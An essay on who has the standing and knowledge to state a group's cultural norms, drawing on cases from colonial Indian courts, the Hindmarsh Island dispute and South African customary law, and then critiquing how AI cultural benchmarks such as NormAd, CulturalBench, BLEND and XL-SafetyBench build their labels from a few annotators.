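*A Limited Defense of Demographic Cultures* (2021) argues that few researchers hold the theory that the critics attribute to them. In this theory, each culture has a hidden essence that explains its members' behaviour, its parts fit tightly together, its members share the same values, and strong boundaries keep it separate from others. Someone who says that Americans are individualistic need not believe any of this. The sentence can be a generic, a kind of generalisation that remains true despite exceptions, just as "Bread has gluten" is true even though some loaves are gluten-free.

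This clears many researchers of essentialism, but it doesn't make generics suitable for a record of norms. A generic doesn't indicate how many exceptions there are. "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true although very few mosquitoes do. One user of a dataset may take the sentence "Indians give jewellery to new parents" to mean nearly all Indians, and another may take it to mean a noticeable minority. "In a 2025 survey, 60 per cent of respondents in this region named jewellery" is also a generalisation, but users can tell what share of respondents it leaves out.

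Anthropologists made a similar reply to Abu-Lughod. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology, some objected that earlier anthropologists had never held the crude idea of culture that the critics attacked. In *Writing for Culture* (1999), Christoph Brumann proposed keeping the word "culture" for the clusters of concepts, emotions and practices that people come to share when they interact regularly. Members of a cluster need not all have the same features, just as members of a family can look alike without all having the same nose.

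Patten offers a different way to identify a culture without assuming that its members agree. On his account, people share a culture when they have been formed by the same influences, such as schools, language and institutions. He compares this to descent, and *A Limited Defense of Demographic Cultures* draws a parallel with species. Platypuses could grow larger or change colour over many generations and remain platypuses because of their ancestry. Similarly, Quebec changed dramatically in the mid-twentieth century but still had a culture of its own.

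If Patten is right, the critics are wrong to conclude that there are no distinct cultures. But his account doesn't establish what the members of a culture believe. Two sisters who went to the same school and the same church share a culture in his sense, even if one became a nun and the other an atheist. A researcher could use his account to decide whom to ask about a norm, but she would still have to ask them.

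### When groups claim a shared culture

Some groups need to present themselves as having a common culture. *Keywords for American Cultural Studies* (2021) describes this idea of a common culture as a warrant for claims based on group identity. A minority that asks for schools in its own language or a religious exemption usually has to explain what its members have in common. If it lists every disagreement among them, officials may conclude that there is no common culture to protect.

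The critics recognise this difficulty. In *Multiculturalism without Culture* (2007), Anne Phillips argues that stories about culture often harm women, but she still wants majority and minority cultural groups to receive equal treatment. Patten asks what entitles her to speak of cultural groups after criticising the idea so thoroughly.

Her position is easier to defend if a group's claim to protection is separate from its description of itself. People can have a good claim to schools in their own language because they speak it and the state neglects it, even if they agree on little else. But the need for a united front doesn't make the group's account of its norms accurate. That need can also give leaders a reason to keep dissenters quiet, as Uma Narayan warned.

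### What remains to certify

The critics' conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can establish facts about a group's norms. A researcher can define a population, such as adults living in Tamil Nadu in 2026, and find out how many of them think a guest ought to refuse the first offer. People choose where to draw that boundary, but they also choose the boundaries of an electoral district, which still has a definite number of voters. Some rules will have nearly universal support in the chosen population, and others will divide it almost evenly.

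A count of this kind can't show which norms are central to a culture or define it, and here the critique is hard to answer. Suppose that 90 per cent of people in a country celebrate a certain festival and 95 per cent brush their teeth in the morning. Someone who calls the festival part of the national culture but leaves out toothbrushing is making a choice that the percentages don't support. She may have good reasons, such as the festival's meaning to people or its difference from customs elsewhere, but another member of the culture could reasonably choose differently. Dey and colleagues left that choice to GPT-4o. Their two students per country could say whether each of the ten sentences seemed right, but their approval couldn't show that these ten mattered most.

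## Knowing a group's norms and having the right to speak for it

If percentages can't determine which norms define a culture, somebody has to choose, and members may ask what gives that person standing, the recognised right to speak for them. Knowing the norms isn't enough to give someone standing, and an elder whom everyone accepts as spokesman may still state a rule wrongly.

A group can give someone standing to speak for it by electing or appointing her. Townsend and Lupin point out that she can also acquire it by taking on the role without anyone objecting. In these cases the speaker, the group and the audience all come to accept that she speaks for the group. Townsend and Lupin are more concerned with people whom outsiders mistake for spokespersons, sometimes even when those people protest. A woman who labels statements about her country for a dataset could end up in this position if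 users treat her answers as the country's.

The right to speak for a group is also limited by subject. A priest, for example, may speak for a village on ritual but not on rents. This right can include the right to say nothing, which matters when a norm is secret.

### Reporting a norm and making one

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), imagined a man shopping from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man's basket doesn't match his own list, he has bought the wrong things, but if it doesn't match the detective's list, the detective has made a mistake. A sentence such as "a woman may be our chief" can work like either list. It is false as a report if the people accept only men. But if someone entitled to change the rule says it to do so, those who still refuse to accept a woman have a reason to change.

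Court rulings on custom are harder to classify. H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961) compares a judge to the scorer in a game, whose decision is final even when he has misapplied the scoring rule. A judge ruling on a people's custom is usually trying to report it, but the parties have to obey her even if she is wrong. Later judges may also follow her, so her mistake can bind people as if it had always been a rule.

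Whether a declaration can make a norm depends on the kind of norm. If a people has a rule that a certain council appoints the chief, whoever the council appoints is chief. A council can't create a social norm this directly, because on Bicchieri's account such a norm depends on what people expect of one another. If elders in the invented country announce that guests may accept food at the first offer, guests will probably keep refusing until they believe their hosts have changed their minds. An announcement by respected people may convince them of this, but so may a false report.

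### Pandits in the courts of British India

In 1772 Warren Hastings, who governed Bengal for the East India Company, ordered its courts to apply Hindu religious law to Hindus and Islamic law to Muslims in disputes over matters such as marriage and inheritance. Few British judges could read the texts, so they relied on Muslim jurists and on pandits, Hindu scholars learned in Sanskrit. The pandits knew the treatises well, but the treatises often differed from what families in a particular village did. The pandits had standing to interpret scripture, but their appointments made them authorities on the law of Hindus in general, including people who had never consulted a Sanskrit text. William Jones, a judge in Calcutta, suspected some of them of inventing rules to suit whoever was asking, and learned Sanskrit partly to check.

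In 1805 the East India Company's highest criminal court in Bengal asked a pandit whether scripture required sati, the burning of widows. He answered that scripture permitted it, except for women who were pregnant, had infant children or were excluded on certain other grounds. British officials concluded that Hindu doctrine encouraged sati, though he had said only that it was permitted. From 1813 they told magistrates to allow voluntary burnings that met the scriptural conditions and to prevent all others.

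Lata Mani, in *Contentious Traditions* (1998), argues that the women burned in sati were marginal to the dispute over it. The participants debated what counted as Hindu tradition and how far the colonial state should interfere. *Pandits, pyres and power* (1999), a Times Higher Education review of the book, identifies the main parties as colonial officials, missionaries and the male elite of Bengal. Even Rammohan Roy, who campaigned against sati, argued largely from scripture, citing texts that recommended an austere life for widows. Nobody asked widows to help decide what their tradition required, though a widow might tell an official whether she was willing to die.

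Officials in the Bengal Presidency recorded 378 widow burnings (sati) in 1815 and 839 in 1818. Some feared that by supervising the practice they had appeared to approve it. The increase is weak evidence that they had, because a cholera epidemic widowed many more women in those years and officials may also have counted more thoroughly. In 1829 the government banned sati. Its defenders then petitioned London, supported by pandits' opinions, and lost.

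The courts dismissed their pandits in 1864, when judges could rely on translations and a long series of precedents that included the pandits' earlier answers. Judges now applied the rule in the books without requiring proof of it, but a family that followed a different custom had to prove that custom.

### The Hindmarsh Island dispute

Developers of a marina on Hindmarsh Island, near the mouth of the Murray River in South Australia, expected a bridge to connect the island to the mainland. In July 1994 Robert Tickner, the federal minister for Aboriginal affairs, banned the bridge for 25 years. According to a summary by the Federal Court of Australia (2001), he said that the area had spiritual and cultural significance for Aboriginal people, particularly women, and that the state government had not adequately consulted Aboriginal women.

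The Ngarrindjeri, the Aboriginal people of the area, had told Tickner about a tradition whose details only certain women were supposed to know. Deane Fergie, an anthropologist working for the bridge's Ngarrindjeri opponents, put those details in envelopes marked for women only. Tickner also appointed a law professor, Cheryl Saunders, to report to him. At a meeting, the women argued about whether to talk to her before they agreed to do so. They believed that anyone who wrongly disclosed the knowledge would suffer harm, and they feared that they might disclose it and still not save the island. Others at the meeting recognised a small group of elders as the custodians of the knowledge.

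Other Ngarrindjeri women then said they had never heard of it. The South Australian government set up a royal commission to investigate, and twelve of them gave evidence. Those who upheld the tradition refused to take part, but said in a statement through their lawyer: "It is our responsibility as custodians of this knowledge to protect it." The commission could not see the envelopes, and Saunders did not testify. In December 1995 the commission concluded that the women's knowledge had been fabricated to stop the bridge. The courts had meanwhile overturned Tickner's ban for procedural reasons, including his failure to consider the public's submissions personally.

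The developers sued for damages in the Federal Court of Australia (*Chapman v Luminis Pty Ltd (No 5)*, 2001). Doreen Kartinyeri, the woman at the centre of the dispute, gave evidence for the tradition with nine other Ngarrindjeri women, and eight dissidents gave evidence against it. The judge, John von Doussa, thought the dissidents and Kartinyeri's nine supporters were all sincere. He also declined to find that Kartinyeri was lying, although she had confused some dates and conversations. He excluded all other men when witnesses described the contents of the envelopes, and he sealed his findings about those contents.

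He then went through the commission's four main reasons for finding a fabrication.

1. *The claim emerged late.* People might invent a secret just before construction began, but the custodians of a real secret might also wait until only disclosure could save the site. Lateness alone therefore couldn't distinguish the two. The developers' account also had a problem with dates. It placed the invention in April or May 1994, but in January two Ngarrindjeri men had already objected that a bridge would destroy the island's character as an island.

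2. *The literature did not mention it.* The developers relied on a major book by the anthropologists Ronald and Catherine Berndt, who had worked mainly with two informants around 1940 and found almost no separation of the sexes in religious matters. But the Berndts had themselves said that their account was incomplete. Other anthropologists found some support for women's secret knowledge in the older material, and von Doussa preferred their evidence. He thought the developers' main expert had decided against the tradition before reading the reports on it.

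3. *Only one woman knew.* This depended on the testimony of Dorothy Wilson, who said that Kartinyeri had claimed to be the only one. Others at the same meetings contradicted her. Von Doussa did not have to decide whether a tradition could survive in one person's memory, though he was inclined to think so, perhaps on condition that more people had once known of it.

4. *The belief was irrational.* Von Doussa accepted that outsiders might not understand how a bridge could threaten the survival of the Ngarrindjeri. He thought this was a poor test of whether people sincerely held a spiritual belief.

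Veronica Brodie testified that she knew of the women's tradition but had told Wilson at one meeting that she did not, because she considered it improper to discuss it with her in that setting. A survey worker in Wilson's place would have recorded a believable "no", so a denial does not by itself show that someone is unaware of a tradition.

Researchers can also influence what people remember. In 1939 a young anthropologist wrote "Birth – Secret" above her notes of an interview with a Ngarrindjeri woman. In 1995 a museum colleague returned the notes to the anthropologist with a letter in which he asked what they meant and told her that he and others saw no evidence of a category of secret women's knowledge. She then testified that "secret" had meant only "private". In court she accepted that the informant might have stopped because she could not go on. One of two words the informant had left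 untranslated meant taboo, secret or sacred.

The commission and the judge, von Doussa, differed partly because they had heard different people. The commission found that the tradition was a fabrication, while von Doussa found only that the developers had failed to prove it was not genuine. He did not certify the tradition as genuine, and said that other people with other evidence might reasonably decide differently.

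His reasoning shares a weakness with the defence of Griaule's Dogon myths. If secrecy explains why most members know nothing and why nobody spoke earlier, it is hard to say what evidence could count against a secret tradition. Von Doussa did have evidence that could have turned out to contradict the claimed tradition, such as the objection in January 1994 and the older anthropological material. But readers cannot judge how well that material fits the contents of the envelopes, which remain confidential.

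The builders resumed work in 1999 and finished the bridge during the trial. In 2010, years after the bridge opened, the state government publicly accepted that the women's knowledge was genuine.

### "Living" customary law in South Africa

South African courts distinguish official customary law, which governments and courts have written down, from "living" customary law, the rules people currently live by. The Natal Code of Zulu Law, an official code dating from colonial rule, made the family head the owner of all family property in the home and required the rest of the household to obey him, according to GhostDigest's *Law Reports*. A man could rely on these certified norms in court, whatever Zulu families had come to think of them, until the Constitutional Court struck them down in 2008.

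In the same year the court decided *Shilubana v Nwamitwa*, a dispute over who should be Hosi, or chief, of the Valoyi, a community in the north of the country. When Hosi Fofoza died in 1968, his eldest child was a daughter, Tinyiko Shilubana. Only men could succeed him, so his brother Richard became chief. *The Role of Traditional Authorities in Developing Customary Laws* (Mmusinyane, 2009) describes what happened next. In 1996 the royal council unanimously resolved to return the chieftainship to Fofoza's line through Shilubana. She did not want to replace her uncle then, and he supported the resolution before changing his mind. When Richard died in 2001, the royal family, the tribal council and representatives of local government and civic organisations proclaimed her Hosi. Richard's son, Sidwell Nwamitwa, went to court.

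Two lower courts ruled for Nwamitwa. They treated the case mainly as a question about what the custom was, and nobody disputed that it had excluded women. The royal council's resolution admitted this, but declared that the Valoyi now allowed a female heir because the new constitution made women equal to men. The lower courts judged the resolution as a record of past custom, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, when it was a decision to change the custom, like the shopper's list.

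The Constitutional Court unanimously overturned their decisions. Constitutionally Speaking's *Victory for woman in developing customary law* (2008) quotes the court as saying that past practice is enough to establish a rule if nothing suggests that it has changed. If people's current practice suggests a change, a judge must weigh the community's freedom to develop its law against legal certainty and the protection of people's rights. The court held that Nwamitwa, who had expected to become chief, had no right to the position that could defeat the change.

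The judges also had to explain why the royal family could change the rule. They reasoned that the family was the community's highest authority on succession, so if it couldn't change the rule, nobody in the community could, and the Valoyi would need a court's permission to install a woman. Custom alone doesn't establish that the family had this power, since a community may have no procedure for deliberately changing a rule. The argument also relies on the constitution, which recognises that communities can amend their customs and requires those customs to respect equality.

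Shilubana won because people with the power to change the rule had changed it. No court polled the Valoyi, and the outcome did not depend on whether most of them favoured a female chief. The court left open who should succeed her. It also left in place the principle that a Hosi is born and not elected, so a Valoyi woman from outside the royal family was no closer to becoming chief than before.

Rautenbach (2019) contrasts this approach, which confirms a community's right to develop its own rules, with earlier cases in which judges imposed changes to the customary law of inheritance. In *Mayelane v Ngwenyama* (2013), the same court's judges disagreed about whether they were confirming a community's rule or changing it. A widow from the Tsonga people, to whom the Valoyi also belong, learned after her husband's death that another woman claimed to be married to him too. All ten judges ruled for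 the widow. According to the Constitutional Court of South Africa's record, six joined a judgment that developed Tsonga customary law, while four wrote or joined separate opinions. The Mail & Guardian reported that those four thought Tsonga custom already required a first wife's consent to a second marriage.

The six judges in the majority thought they were making a rule, while the other four thought they were reporting an existing one. TimesLIVE's *Victory for first wives' club* (2013) quotes a customary law expert who sided with the four and called the rule an "ancient truth". Dafel (2013), in *Mayelane v Ngwenyama and Another (Women's Legal Centre Trust as Amicus Curiae)*, points out that the majority developed the rule without hearing argument on whether it should. The court also ordered officials to send the judgment and a summary to traditional leaders, because people might not know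 about the requirement. If those leaders teach it and families come to expect it of one another, a later researcher will find a Tsonga norm of consent and may be unable to tell how much of it existed before 2013.

### Whether outsiders should defer

In all three countries, outsiders made official decisions about a group's norms. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others* (1991), the philosopher Linda Alcoff asks whether it is ever valid to speak for others, especially for people less privileged than oneself. She argues that listeners interpret and value a statement differently depending on the speaker's social position. Privileged people who speak for others can therefore reinforce the habit of not listening to those others, even if they mean well. One of her examples is Anne Cameron, a white Canadian novelist who wrote about Native women's lives in the first person. Native Canadian writers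 asked Cameron to "move over", and she agreed.

Alcoff rejects the view that people should speak only for themselves, because that would leave some injustices unmentioned and can be a way to avoid responsibility. She wants speakers to examine why they want to speak, consider how their position affects what they say, remain accountable for what they say, and look at its likely effects. She also doubts that anyone can neatly separate speaking for people from speaking about them. Even if an outside scholar says she is only describing a group's norms, and describes them accurately, others may use her account in place of the group's own. This doesn't make the truth of a description depend on who gives it.

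The case for deferring to members rests partly on what they know and partly on their right to speak for the group. Feminist philosophers including Nancy Hartsock and Sandra Harding developed standpoint theory, which holds that social position affects what people can easily learn, and that people with less power have an advantage on some questions. For example, a maid has to learn her employers' rules as well as her own family's, but her employers don't have to learn hers. Most standpoint theorists add that this advantage isn't automatic, because people have to work out, usually together, what their experience shows about their society. The theory therefore gives a researcher a good reason to ask widows about sati, but a much weaker reason to trust whichever member of a group is easiest to reach.

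The other part concerns control. Under the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007), these peoples have a right to maintain, control and protect their cultural heritage and traditional knowledge. This claim holds even when outsiders get things right, and an accurate description of a secret ceremony may harm its custodians more than a garbled one would. Australian law offers custodians limited help. According to Xchanges, the country's High Court refused to extend native title to cultural knowledge, except for control of access to the land or waters where that knowledge is situated. The Hindmarsh women had reason to want more control. They had to disclose part of their knowledge to seek protection for the island, and when they refused to disclose it to the commission, the commission decided without them.

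The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi O. Táíwò accepts much of standpoint theory but objects to how people apply it. In his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020) and his book *Elite Capture* (2022), he observes that people who promise to listen to the most affected usually defer to a member of the relevant group who is already in the room, and rarely contact people elsewhere, such as those in refugee camps. But schooling, money and migration help determine who gets into a university seminar or a meeting of officials, so those present are often among the group's most advantaged members. Deferring to them gives more influence to an elite whose experiences and interests may differ from those of the rest of the group. It also lets the people who defer feel they have done their part. Táíwò would rather they help build institutions that bring in the missing people and information, and judge the results.

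The pandits fit his argument almost perfectly, since they were learned men whom officials consulted about a practice that killed women. The Valoyi royal family was also an elite, but it used its authority to remove a rule against women, so elites don't always favour the existing order. The Hindmarsh Island commission heard only one group of Ngarrindjeri women because the other believed that testifying would betray what they were protecting, so privilege doesn't explain who testified.

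That dispute is also the hardest case for deference. An official who resolved to defer to Ngarrindjeri women would still have had to choose between two groups of them. She couldn't have settled it by deferring to the custodians of the disputed knowledge, because the dissidents denied that the knowledge existed. Táíwò's objection wouldn't have helped her choose either. If she had dismissed one spokeswoman as unrepresentative, she would have had to pick another or decide for herself, and she might have known less than either spokeswoman.

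Deference is easier to justify when the decision belongs to the group, such as who its chief will be or whether to reveal a ceremony. An outsider who knows more still has no right to overrule those with standing to decide, although members may dispute who has that standing and a court may have to protect their rights. But whether most people in the invented country think a guest should refuse food is a question of fact. Its elders may be entitled to tell a researcher not to study their villages or publish what she finds, but their approval of the sentence "our people believe that guests should refuse" does not make it true if most of their people privately disagree.

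## How AI datasets turn a few annotators' answers into a country's norms

Builders of AI datasets recruit a few people from a country, often online, and store the answer that most of them give. They seldom consult elders or courts. Developers then test language models against the stored answers and score a different answer as ignorance of the country. The annotators have no standing to speak for their compatriots, so the quality of a label depends on how much they know or, where opinions differ, how closely they resemble the population.

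### Where the items come from

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola et al., 2024) takes rules of etiquette for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource. The Atlas's makers interview community members and have experts, religious leaders and academics review the entries. GPT-4 turned the rules into 2,633 short stories, each ending with the question of whether a character behaved acceptably and labelled yes, no or neutral.

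One of the Atlas's rules for Egypt is that it is correct to leave a small amount of food on the plate, to signify abundance and show appreciation. In the model's story, Michael eagerly finishes his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal, and the label is "no". That label is stricter than the rule, because recommending that guests leave some food doesn't necessarily condemn finishing it, and a host might be perfectly happy with an empty plate.

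The neutral stories are riskier. For each one, Rao and colleagues took a rule from a country in a different cultural region and had GPT-4 check that it was irrelevant to the Atlas's rules for the country in question. In a story labelled neutral for Mexico, Alex is having lunch at a friend's house and offers some of the meal to another friend who arrives unexpectedly. A Mexican reader might think good manners require this. The story is labelled neutral because the Atlas lists no such rule for Mexico, which is weak evidence that Mexicans have none.

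Contributors to *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) drew on their own experience to think up scenes from daily life, such as Singaporeans reserving seats with packets of tissues. A model turned each scene into a question with four possible answers, and the contributors then revised their questions to make them harder for an AI system. For each of 45 countries and regions, the researchers recruited five annotators through Prolific to answer the questions, selecting them by nationality and by where they had mainly lived before age 18.

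For *BLEND*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked people to answer in their own words. At least two natives of each of 16 countries and regions proposed questions about everyday life, such as what snack is common for preschool children. The researchers kept 500 questions that made sense everywhere, and five people from each place answered them, giving up to three answers to each question. The researchers made several exceptions for North Korea. They could not find enough people who had spent half their lives there, and a South Korean researcher who studies the North's language inspected the data.

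Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models for most of the work on the cultural half of their benchmark, *XL-SafetyBench*. One model searched the web for taboos in ten countries, and another screened them. Two native speakers per country rated the candidates, and the researchers kept the 20 that ranked highest within their categories. Another model then hid each taboo in a longer request. For example, people in Türkiye consider it disrespectful to throw bread away, so a user asks for help with a larger task and mentions in passing that they plan to throw some away. The model being tested passes if it detects the taboo.

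*Susu Box or Piggy Bank* (Acquaye, An and Rudinger, 2024) involved annotators at more stages than the other papers did. Ghanaian and American volunteers wrote the answers, rated them and then chose among them.

| Dataset | People per item | What they had to decide | Rule for keeping an answer | The builders' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalBench, by Chiu and colleagues | 5 | Which of four options are right for the region | At least 4 of 5 choose it | "captures accurate cultural representations" |
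| BLEND, by Myung and colleagues | 5 | Their own answer to an everyday question | Short-answer version: any valid answer. Multiple-choice version: the most votes, and at least two | "everyday cultural knowledge", with no claim to represent all speakers |
| NormAd, by Rao and colleagues | 3, for a sample of 300 stories | Whether rule, story and label fit the Cultural Atlas | Workers endorsed 84.2% on average | The check confirms the dataset's "validity" |
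| The Ghana–US test, by Acquaye and colleagues | 4 to 7 from each country | Which of four answers is best in their own culture | At least 75% choose it, and it had the highest earlier rating | "a consensus among other members of the culture" |
| XL-SafetyBench (cultural half), by Choi and colleagues | 2 | How strongly breaking the norm would offend people in the country | Highest average rank, after either annotator's vetoes | "expert-validated" |

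Published summaries of these procedures can mislead. In a comparison of benchmarks, Chiu and colleagues report that two annotators verified 480 NormAd stories. Those two were Indian graduate students whose accuracy Rao and colleagues were measuring, and they had the relevant rule in front of them. Rao and colleagues validated the dataset separately, with three workers for each of 300 stories.

### What the annotators had to judge

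NormAd's validators came from the United States, Mexico and India, but they checked stories about all 75 countries. They could do this because their task was to compare texts. A worker in Ohio who knows nothing about Egypt can check whether a label follows from a sentence about Egyptian table manners, but not whether the sentence is true, so her approval is no further evidence that the Atlas is right.

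The closest thing to a local check was a small test in which Rao and colleagues gave graduate students from India, China and South Korea, three from each, a dozen stories about their own country. The students knew the country and the general value at stake, such as hygiene in dining, but not the specific rule. Their majority answers matched the labels 91.6 per cent of the time. That is encouraging for those three countries, but the test covered only 36 stories and left out the other 72 countries.

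The best models scored higher on stories from English-speaking countries than on those from the region the researchers call African-Islamic. The researchers attribute this to a Western bias in the models, and they may well be right. But a model can also score lower on Egyptian stories because their labels are worse. Separating the two explanations would require Egyptians to answer the same questions.

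CulturalBench's annotators did judge their own region, but the questions that Chiu and colleagues print are of very different kinds. One is what kind of vehicle Indonesians mostly use on the road, which concerns practice. Another is what the "cultural expectation" is in Peru about when to arrive at a birthday party, which is closer to a normative expectation. A third is how many seasons Bangladeshis traditionally recognise, which anyone who went to school there can probably answer. A fourth is at what age Germans commonly marry, which is better answered from German registry offices' marriage counts than by five people on Prolific. The dataset presents all of these answers as cultural knowledge, with the same kind of label.

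A harder problem is that Choi and colleagues asked XL-SafetyBench annotators to estimate other people's reactions. Annotators scored each taboo from 1, meaning that it was not sensitive or that people no longer observed it, to 5, meaning that breaking it would cause strong offence across most of the population. So an annotator who is deeply offended by wasted bread, but thinks that most Turks have stopped caring, should give a low score. The men in the Riyadh hotel got this kind of estimate wrong about people they knew.

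The annotator has to estimate both how many people would mind a practice and how much they would mind it. A practice that outrages a devout tenth of the country and leaves everyone else indifferent has no obvious place on the scale.

The two annotators' ratings agreed only moderately, with an average weighted kappa of 0.50. This version of Cohen's kappa penalises large differences more than small ones. Closer agreement would not show that the ratings were accurate, since both annotators could overestimate how much their neighbours mind.

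Keeping only the highest-rated taboos makes overestimates more likely. If fifteen taboos would offend about the same number of people, and the annotators' guesses scatter around the truth, the three with the highest ratings will tend to be those whose offensiveness the annotators overestimated. Among the 200 taboos that Choi and colleagues kept, the median rating was the maximum, 5.0.

When annotators judged the taboos, each could also veto an item, but only because the request didn't fit its category or because a native speaker wouldn't plausibly write it. An annotator who thought a taboo had died out could only give it a low score and hope that the other annotator did the same. This rarely mattered, since only one taboo on the final list had a score of 1 or 2 from either annotator. No taboo on the list averaged below 3.5, so that one's scores must have been a 2 and a 5, meaning that one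 native speaker expected strong offence across most of the country and the other expected hardly any.

### What agreement filters remove

Acquaye and colleagues took their approach from cultural consensus theory, although they counted votes and averaged ratings instead of estimating each volunteer's competence. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, first searched existing tests of common sense and picked 200 questions whose stored answers she expected Ghanaians to reject. The researchers rewrote each question in a Ghanaian version, an American version and one with no sign of either country. The volunteers' comments led to 25 more questions, making 225 for each culture.

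Volunteers wrote a correct answer and a tempting wrong one for each question, and volunteers from both countries then rated how likely each answer was. The researchers used the ratings to choose four options for each question, with one high-rated and one low-rated answer from each country. In the last round, four to seven people from each country picked the best option for their own culture. The researchers kept a question if at least three-quarters of these people picked the same option and that option also had the highest earlier rating. Fifty questions failed, which left 175.

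A question can fail this test because it is badly worded, because customs differ between regions, or because people dispute the norm. The rule removes the question in all three cases. Agreement on the remaining questions was high (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, was 0.78 for the Ghanaians and 0.86 for the Americans), but the researchers had already removed the questions on which people disagreed most.

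The same percentage threshold can also be stricter in one country than in another. With four annotators, three have to agree to reach 75 per cent. With seven, six have to agree, because five would be only 71 per cent. An answer that 60 per cent of a population would choose has a 48 per cent chance of passing with four random annotators and a 16 per cent chance with seven. More Ghanaians than Americans had volunteered, so the Ghanaian panels were larger, and an answer that divided opinion was less likely to pass in Ghana than an equally divisive one in the United States.

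Another step removed similarities between the countries. When the top-rated Ghanaian and American answers had similar themes, the researchers moved down the list until they found two that contrasted. This makes sense for testing whether models can tell the countries apart, but it makes the dataset a misleading record of norms, because the answer marked correct for a country may not be its top-rated one.

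One question asks how a man called Kojo can make Bronya, the Ghanaian Christmas, more magical for his family. The Ghanaian answer is to provide enough food, drinks and fun games, and the American answer is to decorate a tree and the house. Acquaye and colleagues mention that Ghana does have Christmas trees, though usually in institutions and not in homes. The answer key would still count a tree in a Ghanaian family's living room as American. These procedures remove disagreement within each country and resemblance between countries. The result is very like Uma Narayan's package picture, though nobody designed the procedures to produce it.

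CulturalBench's rule of four votes out of five shows how much a filter can hide. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the five annotators are a random sample of the population, each giving their own view.

| Share of the population giving the commoner answer | Chance that it becomes the label | Chance that the question disappears | Chance that the rarer answer becomes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
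| 90% | 92% | 8% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 74% | 26% | 0.7% |
| 70% | 53% | 44% | 3% |
| 60% | 34% | 58% | 9% |
| 50% | 19% | 62% | 19% |

If 60 per cent of people in the invented country think that a guest should refuse the first offer of food, the question will probably be dropped, because it is kept only if at least four of the five annotators agree. If it is kept, the file won't show that 40 per cent of people disagree, and there is about a one in five chance that the label will be the minority's view. If 30 per cent of the country has its own way of doing something, that way has a 3 per cent chance of becoming the label, while the majority's has a 53 per cent chance.

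Chiu and colleagues dropped over two-fifths of their questions at this stage, going from more than 3,000 to 1,696. They softened the four-vote rule by letting annotators choose several options, since more than one answer can be right. People in China, for example, use spoons as well as chopsticks. This helps when the same people accept both answers, but not when half the country does one thing and half does another, because neither answer gets four votes. In the end, 142 questions had more than one correct answer.

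The researchers also noticed that their filter was removing local customs. Questions about Wales had failed because annotators elsewhere in the United Kingdom said they didn't know the answers, so the researchers sent those questions to people living in Wales. They could do this only for the United Kingdom and the United States, because Prolific didn't let them select annotators that narrowly in most other places. One published question is about how young Yoruba people in Nigeria greet their elders, and the researchers couldn't restrict it to Yoruba annotators. It passed the filter, presumably because the greeting is famous enough for other Nigerians to know it. The filter would have removed a question about a less famous Yoruba custom.

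BLEND's figures suggest how much disagreement such filters remove. The most popular answer to a question got an average of 3.16 votes out of 5, so a typical question would have failed CulturalBench's test. The comparison is a little unfair because people agree more easily when choosing from four options than when writing their own answers. Myung and colleagues kept the vote counts, and a model gets credit in the short-answer version of their test for any answer an annotator gave.

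In the multiple-choice version, only the answer with the most votes counts as correct. The researchers dropped questions on which every annotator gave a different answer, so two votes out of five can be enough. This version can therefore present a single custom as the country's own, even when the other version shows a range of customs from the same five replies.

When an annotator chose "I don't know", Myung and colleagues usually discarded the reply and asked somebody else. An ethnographer looking for a knowledgeable informant would do the same. This is a sensible way to find out what a custom is, but it makes the custom look better known than it is. Annotators gave nearly two such replies per question in Northern Nigeria, compared with 0.42 in South Korea.

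### Annotators as representatives and as experts

AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make the anthropological objection to all this in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*. They chose 20 benchmarks, read them closely and named six common faults. One is treating individual annotators as representatives of their culture, which they marked in 16 of the 21 datasets in their table (they say they examined 20). The others are drawing on online platforms whose users are mostly Western and urban, equating countries with cultures, reducing moral judgement to survey scales, assuming consensus where people disagree, and stripping situations of their context.

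Their argument draws on Abu-Lughod's. An annotator's choices reflect her own relationship with her culture, which depends on factors such as her class, generation and religion. Dataset builders often report too little about these factors for anyone to judge how they affect her choices. When builders treat the majority's answer as the truth, they treat dissent as error, even though people who share norms ordinarily argue about them.

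AlKhamissi and colleagues are right about the reasoning that benchmark builders rely on, but some of their individual marks are doubtful. They mark NormAd as treating annotators as representatives, though its norms came from the Atlas and its annotators checked texts. They don't mark CulturalBench as assuming consensus, though it keeps only questions on which at least four people in five agreed. They also read the benchmarks without testing the labels, so their study can't show how many labels are wrong. A label can be true even if the argument for it is bad; most Indonesians may well ride motorcycles, for example.

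Builders sometimes call their annotators experts, which suggests they know more than an ordinary member of the culture. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, reviewed 112 papers about machine-learning systems, most of which had a phrase such as "domain expert" or "expert knowledge" in the title. They found no explicit definition of an expert or non-expert in 51 of the papers, and in 29 they could not even infer one. One paper's "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. When papers gave a basis for calling someone an expert, it was usually education or a profession.

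The papers Díaz and Smith read were about machine learning in general, and probably few concerned manners. But their point that the word "expert" marks "whose knowledge should be upheld as canonical" applies especially to norms. Experts in those papers mostly supplied or checked data, and they helped decide what a system should predict in only four instances.

XL-SafetyBench's experts were native speakers who had lived in their country for at least 15 years, held a bachelor's degree and had expertise in a field such as AI safety, law, linguistics or computer science. Ten of the twenty were co-authors of the paper. Legal expertise is useful for the benchmark's category of legal traps, such as rules against insulting a monarch or photographing certain places. Computer science seems less relevant to judging how most Turks feel about bread. A baker in Ankara who sees every day how people treat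 bread would not have qualified without a degree. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such educated annotators may not represent every perspective.

Chiu and colleagues also write of "expert human verification", although their annotators qualified by nationality and childhood residence. Calling them experts gives them more authority but identifies no qualification beyond membership in the culture.

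### Where the builders' defence holds

Dataset builders can reply that many of their items are matters of fact. Nearly everyone who grew up in South Korea knows something about military service, and a regular at Hong Kong's restaurants knows how to ask for more water in the teapot. Consensus theory suits such items, and for them the top row of the table above can describe knowledge instead of opinion. If each of five annotators independently has a 90 per cent chance of knowing the answer, at least four will give the right answer 92 per cent of the time, and at least four will agree on a wrong one less than once in 2,000 times.

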